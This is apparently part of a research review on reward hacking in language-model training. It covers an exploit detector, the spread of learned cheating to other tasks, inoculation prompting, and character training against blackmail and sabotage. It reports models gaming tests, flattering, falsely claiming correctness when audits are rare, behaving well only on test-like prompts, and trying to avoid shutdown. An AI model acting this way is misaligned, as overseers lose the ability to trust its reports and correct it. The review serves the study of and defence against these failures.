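Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor does better because it checks every response during training, whereas the retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can work around. But they freeze the Auditor too, so it is also a one-time fix. The Auditor may instead do better because a dedicated detector that can cancel nearly the whole reward is a stronger intervention than retraining the reward model.

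Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Among high-scoring programs, genuine ones kept 80.5% of their reward and exploits kept 7.3%. If those figures held throughout training and failures earned nothing, an exploit would earn more on average than an honest attempt only on problems the policy solves less than about 9% of the time. Either many problems were that hard, or the policy found exploits that the Auditor recognised less well.

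The method needs access to a reward model's activations. A reward that comes only from unit tests has none, so a developer would have to train a separate detector. The check on genuine examples also requires some measure of the true reward.

### Exploits that spread

A loophole in one task can lead a model to misbehave in others. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of cheating in short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated misconduct, such as trying to avoid being shut down. This was supervised training on examples of cheating, so it doesn't show how often a model would discover such behaviour when trained with a reward.

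*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests that with reinforcement learning. The researchers built four games, each with a loophole that the prompt doesn't mention:

- The model can behave safely on prompts that look like a test and unsafely on others.
- The model reports whether its own answers are correct, and the environment only sometimes audits the report.
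- The reward for a summary counts overlapping words instead of measuring quality.
- The model submits code in a file that also contains an editable score.

Models often learned the exploits, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The self-grading game closely follows the break-even rule, with the audit rate as q. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that when audits were infrequent, models claimed to be correct whether or not they were.

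The two accounts differ on how far the exploits spread. IBM Research likens them to general skills that carry over to new tasks, while the paper's abstract calls transfer "structured but limited", which is the safer reading. The researchers also found that exploits passed from a capable teacher model to students trained on its outputs. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning persisted more than those copied from a teacher.

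Beigi and colleagues found that training the Hacker on one exploit made it use a quite different one more often. Training it only to game code tests raised its flattery rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on flattery raised its rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. The Hacker also learns to evade a detector, so exploits might transfer less in an ordinary policy. Protection carried over less well from flattery to code. An Auditor trained on flattery lowered the gaming of tests from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% for an Auditor trained on code.

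These results strengthen the case for repairing rewards early. Once a model has learned an exploit, closing the loophole removes the incentive to use it, but the model may keep the habit and carry it into environments that the developer never repaired.

### Permitting the exploit in the training prompt

When developers can't remove every exploit from the training data, they can try to change what the model learns from those that remain. Two research groups proposed inoculation prompting for this in October 2025. Developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in prompts used only during training, so the exploit counts as following instructions. This should make the model less likely to learn it as its normal behaviour.

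Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, and added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". These models wrote more correct programs and cheated less than models trained without the instructions. With two of the four instructions, the model outperformed the original model even though every training example was a cheat. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples.

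The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour worked much less well, so the difference between training and test prompts alone can't explain the effect.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the wider misconduct that narrow training can cause. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts in three datasets, including the examples from *School of Reward Hacks*. This greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the added sentence. A model trained this way on cheating may therefore behave better in general and still cheat. Suppressing the exploit itself probably requires a prompt that describes it, as in the experiments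 by Wichers and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the method works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. The arithmetic of supervised training supports this. If a model chooses between two behaviours and gives the demonstrated one probability p, the gradient of that behaviour's log-probability with respect to the model's score for it is 1 − p. The gradient is 0.99 when the behaviour has a probability of 1%, but only 0.10 if the prompt raises the probability to 90%, so training changes the score less.

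Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with a prompt that would elicit the behaviour only if the model had learned an invented fact. The prompt worked as an inoculation after they taught the model the fact, but not before. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which elicited the behaviour more strongly before training tended to protect better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The explanation doesn't fit a fifth case, in which no prompt made the Qwen model cheat before training but the prompts still protected it.

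Small changes in wording can matter a lot. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced flattery, while "respond as if" was much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit broad misalignment or bad advice often failed to do so before training, possibly because the model refused. The researchers had to try ten rephrasings to find a stronger one.

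Both 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, however, asking for the exploit also changes which responses the policy samples. If nearly all of those responses are exploits, training has few honest solutions to reinforce. This may be why true reward initially fell when Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation in Countdown-Code.

Later work shows that inoculation makes the behaviour less common by default but that the model can still produce it, as Dubiński and colleagues found with conditional misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation at an earlier stage of training and marks unsafe material with an invented word. The table gives the resulting model's misalignment scores with and without a cue in the prompt.

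| Cue in the prompt | Questions similar to training | Less similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "Sandbox" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Simulation" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The invented quarantine word | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Ordinary English words brought back much of the behaviour. Prompts that negated the original request often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds. Mentions of a sandbox or a simulation are common in real coding work, so a user could trigger the behaviour by accident.

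A developer can't find all such triggers by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that how closely a prompt reproduces the internal state created by the training prompt predicts whether it will bring back the behaviour better than similar wording does. The evidence is a correlation, based on two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

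*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to make the triggers narrower. It adds the inoculation prompt only to training examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. The clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that negate the request, so the model also sees good behaviour next to wording that resembles the trigger. This requires the developer to know which examples are clean, in which case they could often delete the bad ones instead.

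### Teaching reasons instead of penalising acts

Lowering λ in Wang and Huang's model would mean training an agent to care about the task's real purpose even where the reward doesn't measure it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts at something like this with its Claude models. The researchers measured success with fictional scenarios in which Claude, acting as an agent, could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

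The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, using only responses in which the model behaved well. This lowered the rate of misconduct from 22% to only 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

They then tried training data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data improved test results as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. That result is more convincing because neither dataset imitated the check.

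The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered. To produce the advice data, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%. An appendix describes a related result that mirrors inoculation prompting. Putting a ruthless instruction before well-behaved training responses reduced misconduct more, presumably because the good behaviour was then more surprising, so training reinforced it more strongly.

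Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% without any penalty for blackmail or examples of it.

A later assessment from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training close to the test suppressed misconduct on that test without improving behaviour on the broader check, and they worked with older models and a limited set of scenarios. Training on advice about dilemmas generalised well to one kind of test, but that result doesn't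 show whether it would stop a model from tampering with a test file.

It also matters whether such gains last when later training rewards an exploit. Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning after the constitution training, and the improvements persisted. But they used only environments meant to make the model less harmful, where the reward favored the same behavior as the earlier training. They did not test these methods in environments that reward exploits, and they say they don't believe the methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack there.

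The constitution experiment by Khursheed and colleagues is the closest available test, and it supports this caution. Their constitution-trained models still learned to hack on the coding tasks that rewarded hacking. But the experiment used a small model with much less alignment training than Claude gets, so more thorough training might prevent hacking better.

Under the KL formula, good character training might only delay an exploit. With b = 0.05, an exploit that starts at 1% of responses makes up half of them at the optimum when its net reward advantage is 0.23. If character training first made the exploit a hundred times rarer, the required advantage would be 0.46. At b = 0.001, the two figures are about 0.005 and 0.009, and almost any exploit worth learning has a larger advantage than that. The delay could still be enough to protect a short run.
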